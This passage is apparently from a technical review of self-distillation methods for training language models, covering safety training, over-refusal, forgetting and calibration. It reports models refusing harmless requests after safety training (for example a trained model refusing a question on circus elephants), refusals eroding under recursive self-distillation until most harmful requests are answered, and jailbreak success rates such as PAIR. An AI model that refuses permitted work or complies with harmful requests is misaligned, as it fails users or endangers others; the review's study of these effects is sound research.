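S = 100 − average of five percentages (harmful answers on three tests and refusals of harmless requests on two)

A model that refused every request would score 60, and one that answered every request would score 40. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 55.76 before training, 69.23 after ThinkSafe and 78.08 after OPSA. About two thirds of OPSA's 8.85-point lead over ThinkSafe came from fewer harmful answers, and the rest came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. For Qwen3-0.6B, most of the lead (3.3 of 5.5 points) came from fewer refusals of harmless requests.

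OPSA increased over-refusal in all five models. The worst case was Qwen3-1.7B, which refused none of the WildBenign prompts before OPSA and 20.8% afterwards.

Average accuracy on reasoning and coding fell by 0.4 points with OPSA, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 4.5 with SFT on the larger model's answers. But OPSA's average combines gains in coding with losses in mathematics. MATH-500 scores fell in every model, from 75.7% to 64.1% in the smallest and from 97.0% to 96.4% in Qwen3-8B. OPSA therefore reduces the safety tax but does not remove it, and small models still lose substantial accuracy in mathematics.

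### Where in the answer the model learns to refuse

Fu and colleagues suggest that OPSA weakens the model's other abilities less because its training signal is concentrated on the tokens that determine whether the model complies. On 500 answers that the original Qwen3-0.6B had generated to harmful requests, they measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those of a copy given the safety instruction. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the 30th. It was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly".

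After training, OPSA's student was closer to the self-teacher at these positions than ThinkSafe's was. This is weak evidence that OPSA works better for that reason, because OPSA trains the student to reduce this distance. Jailbreak tests provide some independent support. Attacks on the opening of the answer never succeeded against the Qwen3-1.7B and 8B models trained with OPSA. OPSA had a lower average attack success rate than ThinkSafe in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and attack, but it did worse on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that adapts to the model's replies.

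Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, tested the importance of early tokens more directly by limiting the length of the student's training answers. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B handled 54.4% of harmful requests safely. Training on only the first 32 tokens of each answer raised this to 80.3%. The best fixed length, 512 tokens, raised it to 85.1%, while 1,024 tokens raised it to only 82.8%.

Longer answers can hurt because the self-teacher has to continue from the student's text. Once the student has written many sentences of a harmful plan, even a model with the safety instruction may continue it. EOPSA therefore checks how often the self-teacher can still turn the student's unfinished answer into a safe one. It trains on the longest of three lengths (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which the self-teacher succeeds at least 75% of the time.

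EOPSA also trains only on token positions that appear relevant to safety, such as one where the student would write "Then" and the self-teacher would write "But". This leaves about seven tokens per answer for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with about 650 in ordinary self-distillation. The filter raised the safety score from 86.1% to 91.2% and average reasoning accuracy from 60.5% to 61.7%.

But other tokens also carry the safety signal. When Liu and colleagues trained only on function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, the safety score still rose from 54.4% to 75.6%. So filtering out the obvious words does not reliably keep part of an instruction from reaching the student. Tang and colleagues found the same with preferences for animals.

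### A second test of OPSA

Liu and colleagues also reran OPSA and ThinkSafe with their published code and settings. They included STAR-1, a form of SFT on safe answers from a stronger model. They counted a harmless request as refused unless the model answered it fully and without needless warnings. These are their results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Method | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding accuracy |
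|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| STAR-1 | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO | 83.7% | 13.4% | 60.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9% |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% |

In Fu and colleagues' tests, OPSA had slightly improved this model's average accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' rerun, it lowered the average by 2.9 points, about as much as ThinkSafe did. ThinkSafe also kept slightly more accuracy on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while OPSA kept more on a seven-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The two groups used different coding tests, and Liu and colleagues were comparing OPSA with their own method. Even so, the rerun casts doubt on the claim that on-policy training is what protects reasoning. OPSA's advantage in refusing harmful requests held up better.

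EOPSA also worked on larger models. On Qwen3-32B, the share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 74.0% to 99.7%, while average accuracy changed by only 0.34 points. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 7.4%. The seven-billion-parameter R1-Distill model refused the most harmless requests, 14.6% after EOPSA and 12.6% after OPSA.

### Teaching a written policy

OPSA and EOPSA state in the self-teacher's prompt whether the request is harmful or harmless. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead give the self-teacher a written policy to apply to each request. For general safety, they adapted a risk document from NIST, the US standards institute. The method needs no example answers, so a developer could use it as soon as a new rule appears.

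A strong language model first writes requests that would violate the policy. To select the most useful ones, Wu and colleagues have the model answer each request with and without the policy, then calculate

s = ℓ(answer without the policy) − ℓ(answer with the policy)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to the answer without having read the policy. If the values are −0.3 and −1.8, the score is 1.5, which means the policy leads to an answer the student would rarely give. Training uses the requests with the highest scores. The score measures only how unusual the policy made the answer, not whether it made the answer safer. Even so, compared with a random selection of the same number of requests, this selection raised the share of resisted attacks from 74.1% to 87.6% on one jailbreak test and from 72.0% to 84.2% on another.

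The student then trains towards a moving-average self-teacher by reverse KL, which Wu and colleagues chose to discourage answers that violate the policy. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Harmful requests and jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Knowledge, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
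| SFT on safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

PolicyAlign reduced the model's answer rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, by 5.6 percentage points, less than half the drop from SFT. The trained model was safer without the policy than the original model was with it. The moving self-teacher may explain this, because it becomes safer as the student does.

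Changing the self-teacher during training can be risky, though. In a test without EOPSA's length limit and token filter, Liu and colleagues replaced the self-teacher with the current student every 100 steps. The safety score rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but average accuracy fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. PolicyAlign's general safety training lasted only 50 steps, so its results do not cover longer runs.

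PolicyAlign trains only on requests that violate the policy. *SafeSteer* (2026) provides evidence that this need not teach the student to refuse everything. Its teacher, which the researchers had steered towards refusal, refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student did not over-refuse. Those instructions were ordinary, however, and PolicyAlign's losses on XSTest suggest that borderline requests are harder.

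Wu and colleagues repeated the training with professional codes for medicine, law and finance. The average harmfulness of the model's answers on a financial test, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 to 2.21. The model still answered 99.3% of harmless financial requests, compared with 85.6% after SFT, and its score on financial questions stayed at 42.0%. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3% with PolicyAlign and to 46.0% with SFT.

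### Answers that comply but help less

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher a set of safety principles and trained a four-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Its score on one safety test rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. On another benchmark, the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 95.0% to 96.6%, though this share doesn't show whether the answers became less useful.

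But when judges compared the trained model's answers with the original's, its win rate for helpfulness was only 25%, where 50% would mean no change. The answers had become shorter, less varied and more formulaic. Asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and warned that they were abusive. The trained model opened with a refusal, explained briefly why the training was cruel and offered information on elephant welfare instead.

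Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the self-teacher, which gives shorter and more cautious answers when its prompt contains the principles. They argue that reverse KL then amplifies this tendency. When they added forward KL at positions where the self-teacher was uncertain, helpfulness recovered to 45.9%, but most of the safety gains disappeared.

PolicyAlign also combines a written policy with reverse KL. Its tests check whether the model answers XSTest questions and gets exam questions right, so they could miss a similar decline in the quality of ordinary answers. OPSA and EOPSA have the same gap in their evaluations, although their separate instruction for harmless requests may help prevent such a decline.

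### Whether the refusals would last

All of these trials test the model soon after safety training. A developer may later use self-distillation again to teach chemistry or coding, with no safety rule in the self-teacher's prompt. The trials do not show whether the model's refusals would persist after this later training.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) gives reason for concern. The study used ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Phi-4 models, which already refused many harmful requests. The models trained repeatedly on their own answers to 20 harmful requests, all of which they had initially refused or answered safely. The self-teacher's extra context was harmless, such as the word "Excellent". Each updated student became the next self-teacher.

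When the self-teacher wrote the training text, Qwen3's compliance on a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%. When the student wrote it, compliance with the same cue reached 47% to 57% across the two models. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also weakened them. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following held up.

These figures overstate the risk from ordinary later training, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report results from the stage of training when compliance was highest and used harmful requests as training prompts in the main experiments. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem, but specially selected harmless prompts did. On-policy training with the selected prompts raised compliance from 31% to 53% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 70% in Phi-4.

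In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan (2026) studied a more typical series of tasks: coding, summaries in German and science questions. The training was ordinary fine-tuning rather than self-distillation, and it eroded the models' safety. Training them to match the original model's token probabilities largely prevented this, lowering the attack success rate by an average of 5.4 points but raising over-refusal by 5.1.

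Neither study started with a model that had learned its refusals through OPSA, EOPSA or PolicyAlign. Such refusals could be more or less durable than an ordinary released model's. Testing this would require training a model with one of these methods, then teaching it several unrelated skills by self-distillation, and repeating the harmful and harmless requests after each stage.

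## Trials of changes that make the signal safer to use

Some attempts to limit the damage from self-distillation change the self-teacher's weights, its extra context or the tokens it grades. Others constrain the student with something outside the loop, such as a reward or an earlier version of the model, or repair the model afterwards. Most trials measure accuracy in mathematics, science or coding. A few include instruction-following or stated confidence, and almost none test refusals.

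### How fast the self-teacher changes

In SDPO's coding experiment, the self-teacher became more accurate as its weights followed the student's. Hübotter and colleagues compared four ways of setting the teacher's weights, with three training runs for each:

| Self-teacher | Best coding accuracy | Average accuracy over 90 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the current student | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% | 44.4% |
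| Moving average (1% per step) | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| "Trust region": a blend of the current and starting teachers | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Training eventually broke down when the teacher was an exact copy of the student. The other three teachers' scores differed by less than two points, so most of the benefit came from making the teacher change more slowly, and freezing it altogether lowered the score only slightly.

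In mathematics, freezing the teacher worked better than updating it. When Kim and colleagues moved the teacher 5% of the way towards the student after each step, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further than with a frozen teacher. They describe a feedback loop in which the solution in the teacher's prompt makes its predictions more confident and the student learns that confidence. Updating the teacher towards the student then makes the teacher more confident too, and the solution in its prompt adds to that confidence again.

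For example, suppose a model writes "wait" at some point with 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and seeing the solution halves those odds. A frozen teacher's target stays at 1 to 8, about 11%, however long training lasts. If the teacher instead copies the student each time the student reaches the target, the solution halves the odds again in every round. After five rounds they are 1 to 128, a probability of less than 1%.

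The same loop can amplify any habit that the context encourages, including the repeated "\boxed" commands in Wang and colleagues' four-subject experiment. If the teacher is updated by 5% per step, its starting weights lose half their influence after about 14 steps, compared with 69 steps at 1%. When Wang and colleagues tried five update speeds in mathematics, 1% gave the best overall results and 5% the worst. In tool use, a frozen teacher did best, although 5% was competitive. The coding and mathematics results are therefore compatible, since slow updates are usually safe and fast ones are risky.

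Wang and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the teacher stays frozen for ten steps and then moves towards the student in one jump. A jump of 40% covers about as much ground as ten steps of 5%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. These are the results of training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics:

| Self-teacher | AIME | GPQA (science) | Logic puzzles | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
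| No training | 32.71 | 62.94 | 81.62 | 67.43 |
| Moving average, 5% per step | 34.38 | 55.87 | 73.68 | 65.34 |
| 40% jump every ten steps | 55.00 | 59.03 | 73.50 | 71.84 |
| Frozen | 56.42 | 58.72 | 74.50 | 71.88 |
| Full copy every ten steps | 57.50 | 60.86 | 74.68 | 72.94 |

Replacing the 5% moving average with the matching jumps raised the average score by 6.5 points, but only to the level of a frozen teacher. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from AIME. A full copy every ten steps scored about one point higher than freezing the teacher.

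The feedback loop alone doesn't easily explain this last result, because a full copy should compound the teacher's confidence most. Wang and colleagues instead blame step-to-step noise, since a teacher that changes constantly passes on its random fluctuations at every token. Their runs may also have been too short for much compounding. The self-teacher was given one of the model's own successful attempts, which probably contained more rechecking than the solutions in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

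None of the schedules prevented forgetting. With every schedule, the model ended below the untrained model on GPQA and at least six points below it on the logic puzzles. A better schedule can keep training stable, but the student still learns to give answers that depend on the self-teacher's extra context.

### What the self-teacher sees

If a full solution suppresses useful doubt, a developer can show the teacher less of it. Kim and colleagues removed the worked reasoning from what the teacher saw, which reduced the drop in mathematics performance but did not eliminate it. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, this version of SDPO scored about as well as GRPO on the training problems while its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily, so a developer who watched only the training score would have missed the decline.

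*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* tests shorter hints more systematically. A large Qwen model read 29,434 problems with their solutions and wrote three hints for each: the name of a suitable method, a description of the problem that did not depend on any method, and the problem's category. The researchers then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with each kind of context. The teacher stayed frozen and used thinking mode, while the student replied directly during training. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions:

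| Teacher's extra context | Average length (tokens) | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named method | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Description of the problem | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

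The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the smallest model did best with the full solution. This may be because a weak model cannot reconstruct the worked steps from a hint.

These scores are biased in favour of the trained models, because the researchers took the best of eight checkpoints separately for each competition but tested the original model only once. At the final checkpoint, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with full solutions scored 60.9%, barely above its starting point. The advantage of hints also shrank when the researchers repeated some of the runs. Over three runs, the category hint beat the full solution by an average of 1.0 point at 4 billion parameters and 0.5 at 8 billion. The researchers did not repeat the runs with the named method, which had produced the 1.6-point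 gain.

Cutting the solution short worked less well than rewriting it as a hint. Given the first 10% of the solution and the final answer, the four-billion-parameter model reached 63.9%, higher than with the full solution but lower than with any of the three hints. Writing the hints adds a step before training but does not require an especially strong model. When Qwen3-8B wrote them, the two larger students again did better with hints than with full solutions.

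The researchers also tested logic, science and mathematics in seven languages. No single type of context was best throughout. They did not test refusals or calibration, but they used a model to judge how often the student models went back over their work on AIME 2024. Compared with full solutions, the best-scoring hints made this more frequent in the smallest student and less frequent in the two larger ones. The gains in accuracy therefore do not show that shorter context preserves this behaviour.

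Hübotter and colleagues, who developed SDPO, recommend a simpler change for coding, which is to leave the student's failed program out of the teacher's prompt. Including it made the teacher more likely to repeat the same approach. Without it, the student's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 48.3% and its average token entropy rose from 0.23 to 0.38. The change requires no extra computation. However, higher entropy does not guarantee a wider range of solutions.

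### Which tokens and questions count

A developer can also keep the teacher and its context but ignore some of its feedback. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, left the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss to stop students from writing "Based on the text…". This needs no extra compute but only affects habits that show up at the start of an answer. It would be a poor choice for safety training, because much of the signal that teaches a model to refuse is in those opening tokens.

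Another option is to train only on the final response, without the reasoning. Wang and colleagues did this in their main experiments, then tried including the reasoning. This helped with tool use, where reasoning is short and follows a fixed structure, but hurt in mathematics and science. They suggest that long reasoning contains redundant checks, formatting habits and mistaken intermediate claims that are not worth copying. Kim and colleagues consider some of those checks essential. Both groups could agree that a self-teacher with the solution in its prompt is bad at teaching the student when to check its work.

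*DemoPSD* adjusts the strength of the feedback at each token. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), who developed the method in *DemoPSD*, assume that a large disagreement between teacher and student means that the teacher is relying on information the student lacks. They measure the disagreement d with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and convert it into a weight:

α = 2 · α_max · ( σ(β · d) − 0.5 )

Here σ is an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large inputs, β sets how quickly the weight rises, and α_max is its upper limit. The student then trains towards a mixture of the two predictions:

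target(a) ∝ q(a)^(1 − α) · p(a)^α

When teacher and student agree, α is zero and the target is the teacher's prediction q. When they disagree, the target moves back towards the student's own prediction p.

The earlier programming example shows a problem with this method. The user's correction led the self-teacher to raise the probability of "n" from 0.25 to 0.85, but with α at 0.5, the target for "n" would be only 0.59. The disagreement was large because the feedback was useful, yet the method treats it as a warning sign. It can't distinguish a correction the student needs from a shortcut that depends on seeing the solution.

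The mixture also slows the student's movement towards the teacher more than it limits how far the student eventually moves. The target includes the student's current prediction, so it moves as the student moves. If the teacher and context stay fixed and α is below 1, the student would stop only when its prediction matched the teacher's. The protection therefore depends partly on ending training early.

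Li and colleagues report that DemoPSD outperformed SDPO and GRPO on questions in four sciences, with accuracy gains of up to 4.2%. They also report token entropy 35% to 97% higher than SDPO's during training. On GPQA, which they did not train on, SDPO's accuracy gradually declined while DemoPSD's held up. These tests support the method for scientific reasoning, but they do not cover refusals, instruction-following or calibration.

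Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, weight whole questions instead of tokens. If the model answers a question correctly in a fraction p of its attempts, they multiply SDPO's loss for that question by

w = √( p · (1 − p) )

and then rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the questions that still count. Before rescaling, a question that the model gets right half the time has a weight of 0.50, and one that it gets right in one of eight attempts has a weight of 0.33. A question on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails has a weight of zero.

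With this weighting, as in GRPO, the model does not change when all its attempts earn the same reward. Lai and colleagues consider this important for retention. Ordinary SDPO can keep changing the style of answers that are already correct. The weighting requires no extra attempts because SDPO already generates and checks several for each question. However, it discards error messages from questions the model has never solved, and learning from such messages is one of SDPO's main advantages over GRPO.

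On science questions and tool use, the weighting raised SDPO's average accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.8 points for Olmo-3-7B. Accuracy by majority vote among 16 answers rose by 4.3 and 3.0 points, respectively. On Qwen3-8B, weighting by the square root of p(1 − p) worked better than weighting by p(1 − p) itself, and updating the weights during training worked better than fixing them in advance. The experiments measured only the trained skills, so they don't show whether the weighting reduces forgetting.

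Other methods vary the source of feedback within training. Liu and colleagues describe TRACE, which divides tokens between self-distillation and GRPO, and SRPO, which uses self-distillation for failed attempts and GRPO for successful ones. SRPO should better protect correct answers that contain useful doubt, because the self-teacher no longer grades them. Talaei and colleagues' method, in which the self-teacher writes some of the text, is one of the few in this group tested for retention, and it caused less forgetting than SDFT.

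### Mixing in a reward

A check on the final answer gives training a signal that does not depend on the self-teacher's interpretation. Hübotter and colleagues combined SDPO's advantage with GRPO's:

A = λ · A_GRPO + (1 − λ) · A_SDPO

The trial used λ = 0.9, which weights the GRPO advantage by 0.9 and the self-teacher's advantage by 0.1. Suppose a successful attempt has a GRPO advantage of 0.75 and contains the word "wait", to which the self-teacher gives an advantage of −1.5. Self-distillation alone would make the word less likely, but the combined advantage is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.525, so the word becomes more likely. In a failed attempt with a GRPO advantage of −0.25, a correct token with a self-teacher advantage of 0 would get a combined advantage of −0.225 and become less likely.

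Mixing SDPO with GRPO clearly improved coding accuracy for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose self-teacher was unreliable. For stronger models such as Qwen3-8B, the mixture did slightly worse than SDPO alone. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that GRPO's cruder signal can hold back a capable model. They judged the mixture by coding accuracy, so their results don't show whether a reward protects expressions of doubt in practice, as the "wait" example suggests it could.

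Yang and colleagues' *Self-Distilled RLVR* gives the reward more control. As Liu and colleagues explain, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher affects only the size of the change. The self-teacher could therefore weaken the reinforcement of "wait" in a correct answer but not reverse it. Both approaches need answers that a program can check, and a reward for correctness does not measure refusals or tone.

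### Matching a frozen earlier model

An earlier version of the model can serve as an anchor where no checker exists. Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, add such an anchor to supervised fine-tuning. Their method, Ambient SFT, trains on example answers as usual but also penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself:

L = −ln p(a*) + λ · KL( q_T ‖ p_T )

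Here a* is the next token in the example answer, p is the student's prediction and q is the frozen model's. The subscript T means that both predictions have been softened with temperature T, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

If the frozen model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new data favour the reverse, the penalty for switching is 1.76 nats at T = 1. At T = 2.5, the setting in most of the experiments, the 90% softens to 71% and the penalty falls to 0.36 nats. The student can then change its most likely token with less penalty, while the frozen model still supplies information about all the alternatives that the example answer leaves out.

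Daras and colleagues prove that a student that matched the softened predictions exactly would also match the original ones. The anchor is loose only because training on the example answers works against it. 75% of training steps use only the example answers and 25% use only the anchor, which makes training take about 1.1 times as long.

Daras and colleagues fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 examples of instructions and answers. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column shows results with a separate temperature for each of the 21 sources in the training data.

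| Test | Before training | SFT | Ambient SFT | Ambient SFT, temperature set by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 56.2 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| MATH | 48.5 | 38.7 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 93.1 | 82.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.8 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 77.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 70.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.1 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 76.1 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 |

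Ambient SFT kept most of the knowledge and coding ability that ordinary SFT damaged, but it improved instruction following less. The frozen model did not follow instructions well, so the anchor pulled the student back towards its old behaviour. Setting the temperature by source closed this gap for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and nearly closed it at 1.7 billion, but slightly lowered scores for factual knowledge.

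Across models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the average relative improvement over SFT was 8.0% to 20.3%. Relative gains exaggerate changes in low scores. For the smallest model, MATH alone rose from 24.3 to 40.4, which accounts for about 8 of the 20.3 percentage points. That model's average was 9.0% higher before fine-tuning than after SFT, which means that much of its improvement came from avoiding the damage done by SFT.

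Stopping SFT early did not have the same effect. On a larger set of 215,000 examples, extending SFT from two to six passes through the data raised IFEval from 71.0 to 80.8 but lowered MATH from 37.3 to 30.0. With Ambient SFT, IFEval rose from 63.8 to 73.4 while the other scores stayed within about two points. A developer who needs the strongest instruction-following might still prefer ordinary SFT.

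Softening the anchor made the most difference when Daras and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on reasoning examples. The strict anchor (T = 1) lowered the average score by 7.3% relative to SFT, while Ambient SFT raised it by 3.5%. The model still learned to reason with the strict anchor. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 10.6 to 36.2, compared with 39.8 after SFT and 44.5 after Ambient SFT.

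None of these tests covers refusals, and a base model would have few to preserve. A company that adapts a released assistant could use that assistant as the anchor instead. Ruellan's experiments suggest that this can protect refusals but also cause some over-refusal. Ambient SFT still trains on outside answers, and Daras and colleagues leave its extension to reinforcement learning for future work.

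### Blending old and new weights

Weight merging restores some of the old model after training has finished. If W₀ is the set of weights before training and W₁ the set afterwards, the merged model is

W = (1 − s) · W₀ + s · W₁

With s = 0.5, each weight lies halfway between its old and new values. Wang and colleagues applied this to the Qwen3-4B-Thinking model they had trained on mathematics with SDPO. Its GPQA score had fallen from 62.94 to 58.72, and blending the weights raised it to 62.25, recovering more than four fifths of the loss. Its score on logic puzzles had fallen from 81.62 to 74.50 and recovered less, rising to 76.42.

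Another version uses singular value decomposition to find the 16 strongest patterns of change in each weight matrix, discards the rest, and adds those 16 to the old weights at half strength. The idea is that the strongest patterns carry the new skill, while the weaker ones contribute more to forgetting.

| Test | Before training | SDPO | SDPO, simplified and blended | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
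| AIME | 32.71 | 56.42 | 50.21 | 44.67 |
| GPQA | 62.94 | 58.72 | 61.62 | 62.83 |
| Logic puzzles | 81.62 | 74.50 | 79.38 | 80.82 |
| Tool use | 48.90 | 52.06 | 48.90 | 50.48 |
| General knowledge | 86.02 | 85.47 | 86.40 | 85.74 |
| Average of ten tests | 61.60 | 64.26 | 64.06 | 64.47 |

The simplified blend kept about three quarters of the gain on AIME and recovered most of the lost logic score. But it also removed the improvement in tool use, so blending does not cleanly separate wanted from unwanted changes. The average score barely changed and remained slightly below GRPO's.

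Merging needs no further training, and a developer can test several values of s on the behaviours that matter. That makes it attractive for restoring refusals and calibration, but Wang and colleagues tested neither. A value that restores science scores might not restore refusals. Merging also helps SFT in Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan's experiments, so its success is not a reason to prefer self-distillation.

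*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes an alternative that leaves the original model's weights unchanged. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model then writes its own answer with the first one in its prompt. The original model can draw on the fine-tuned model's knowledge, but each reply requires running both models.

### Restoring lost behaviour from an earlier model

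In October 2025, Lu at Thinking Machines tested whether an earlier version of a model could be used to repair damage from later training. Lu wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. Training Qwen3-8B on the documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%.

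Lu first tried to prevent the loss by mixing in ordinary chat with replies that Qwen3-8B itself had written. A mixture with at least 30% chat preserved most of the instruction-following, but no mixture preserved all of it. Training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) did not solve the problem either, and the model learned less about the company.

The repair used on-policy distillation. The damaged model wrote replies to general chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B graded every token. The teacher knew nothing about the company, but the prompts were unrelated to the documents, so its ignorance did little harm:

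| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| After the repair | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered four of the six lost points on IFEval. The score on company questions also rose five points, perhaps because following instructions better can help a model apply what it has learned. Lu suggests that developers could alternate between teaching new material and restoring old behaviour.

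A related experiment shows why the teacher should grade new text as the student changes. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own replies. In theory this should have left the model unchanged, but its instruction-following declined at every practical learning rate. This may be because each small batch differs by chance from the model's usual output, so the first updates shift the model slightly and the fixed replies are no longer on-policy. When a frozen teacher grades fresh replies, its grades correct this drift.

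Shenfeld and colleagues also tried to repair SFT models by distilling from the original model, but this restored only part of what the models had lost. How well a repair works probably depends on how much damage there is and how well the prompts cover the lost behaviour. Lu's experiment measured one behaviour, and chat prompts may not include enough harmful requests to restore refusals. A developer could add such requests, provided the earlier model handled them well.

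### Teaching the model how confident to be

Self-distillation can also affect how much confidence a model reports. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 1. A self-teacher that is given a correct solution can justifiably predict a score near 1. The student learns to give similar scores without access to the solution.

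Their method, CaOPD, replaces that target with the student's own success rate:

1. The student answers the question several times without extra context, and a program checks the answers.
2. The researchers calculate the share of correct answers. If three out of eight are right, it is 0.375.
3. They write this number over the confidence statement in the student's answer and over the one in the self-teacher's prompt.
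4. Self-distillation then proceeds as usual.

The self-teacher still shows the student how to solve the problem, but the confidence target now reflects what the student can do alone. The results are for Qwen3-8B on science questions. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so zero is perfect.

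| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 | 0.587 |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 | 0.486 |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 | 0.266 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | +12.9 | 0.157 |
| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 | 0.141 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their figures show the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowing. SDFT and SDPO raised accuracy by more than they raised average confidence. The same happened with both methods on tool use and with a second model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The models remained badly overconfident after training.

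The stronger evidence of harm is that confidence can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones and counted how often the correct answer had strictly higher confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this share fell from 39.6% to 8.5% after SDFT, because the model gave nearly every answer the same high confidence. CaOPD raised the share to 55.5%. On science questions, the share after SDFT rose for Qwen3-8B but fell for Olmo.

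A small overconfidence gap can also hide errors in both directions. With CaOPD added to SDFT, Qwen3-8B's gap on tool use was only −0.7 points, but its calibration error was still 0.228. The model was too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the gap.

CaOPD stayed better calibrated than SDFT when the subject changed. After training on tool use alone, calibration error on chemistry questions was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT. When training continued on science after tool use, the error was 0.126 with CaOPD and 0.513 with SDFT, although the two methods reached similar accuracy. SDFT therefore retained skills but did not produce well-calibrated confidence.

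Two other methods, RLCR (2025) and CAR (2026), build calibration into the reward for reinforcement learning. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.143 with RLCR and 0.151 with CAR, close to CaOPD's 0.141. But its accuracy was only 65.8% with RLCR and 61.6% with CAR, compared with 74.5% for ordinary GRPO and about 80% for SDPO with or without CaOPD. In this comparison, CaOPD's main advantage was improving calibration without reducing accuracy.

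The extra computation CaOPD needs depends on the method it modifies. SDPO already generates several answers per question, so CaOPD can reuse them. SDFT needs about eight additional answers per question, because success rates based on fewer answers proved too coarse. CaOPD also needs a way to check answers. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate from how consistent the answers are, but this could reward a mistake that the model makes every time.

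CaOPD corrects only the confidence number at the end. The self-teacher still has the solution during the reasoning before it, and can still make the student less likely to write "wait" or recheck a step. The experiments also don't test whether the model declines to answer when it should. An unanswerable question would have a success rate of zero, so CaOPD might teach a model to report very low confidence on such questions if the training data included them.

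## What developers report from production models

Companies now use some of these signals to train models they release, at a much larger scale than most of the experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Technical reports from 2026 show which methods developers used and at what stage. They seldom show how much a method contributed, because that would require training a second copy of the model without it.

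### Three practices called distillation

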